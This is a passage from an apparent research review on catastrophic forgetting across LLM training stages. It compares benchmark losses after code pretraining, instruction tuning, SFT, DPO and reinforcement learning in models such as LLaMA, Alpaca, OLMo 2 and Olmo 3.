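Later gains mostly offset the "knowledge" losses, but the "culture" losses accumulated. The s1.1 models are unlikely to have relearned the knowledge, since they trained on only a small set of worked solutions. The knowledge may have survived instruction tuning, but reasoning could also have improved scores on the object-counting questions in the "knowledge" group.

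Losses also added up when a model was trained on code before instruction tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model's liberal arts score fell from 74.2% to 67.6% after further pretraining on code, and then to 63.3% after instruction tuning. With instruction tuning alone, the score was 73.0%.

The order of stages may matter too. Yun Luo and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Alpaca, on the same five tasks in sequence. LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca's fell only from 39.3% to 29.9%. Broad instruction tuning seems to have protected Alpaca from the narrow training that followed. But BLOOMZ, which was also instruction-tuned, lost more than its base model, BLOOM, and the researchers tried only one order of the five tasks. In other work, later stages have both repaired and caused damage. DPO reversed some of the effects of SFT in CapTrack,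 and safety training undid much of what reasoning models had learned.

Models with public checkpoints let researchers examine each training stage more closely. OLMo 2 follows the *Tulu 3* (2024) recipe of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). The two families have different base models and data, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of stage order.

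Olmo 3 is more useful because several versions share one base model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter "Instruct" version starts from the "Think" version after SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, and then goes through SFT on another 2.2 million examples. Comparing it with the base model at that point would therefore measure the combined effect of two rounds of SFT. The "RL-Zero" versions are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so they can be used to study its effects without any earlier SFT.

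*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) classifies both MMLU and PopQA as tests of knowledge recall, but MMLU lists the possible answers and PopQA does not. If a training stage lowered only the PopQA score, the model might still recognize facts it no longer produced. If the model stopped producing a fact after SFT but produced it again after DPO or reinforcement learning on unrelated material, SFT would not have erased the fact.
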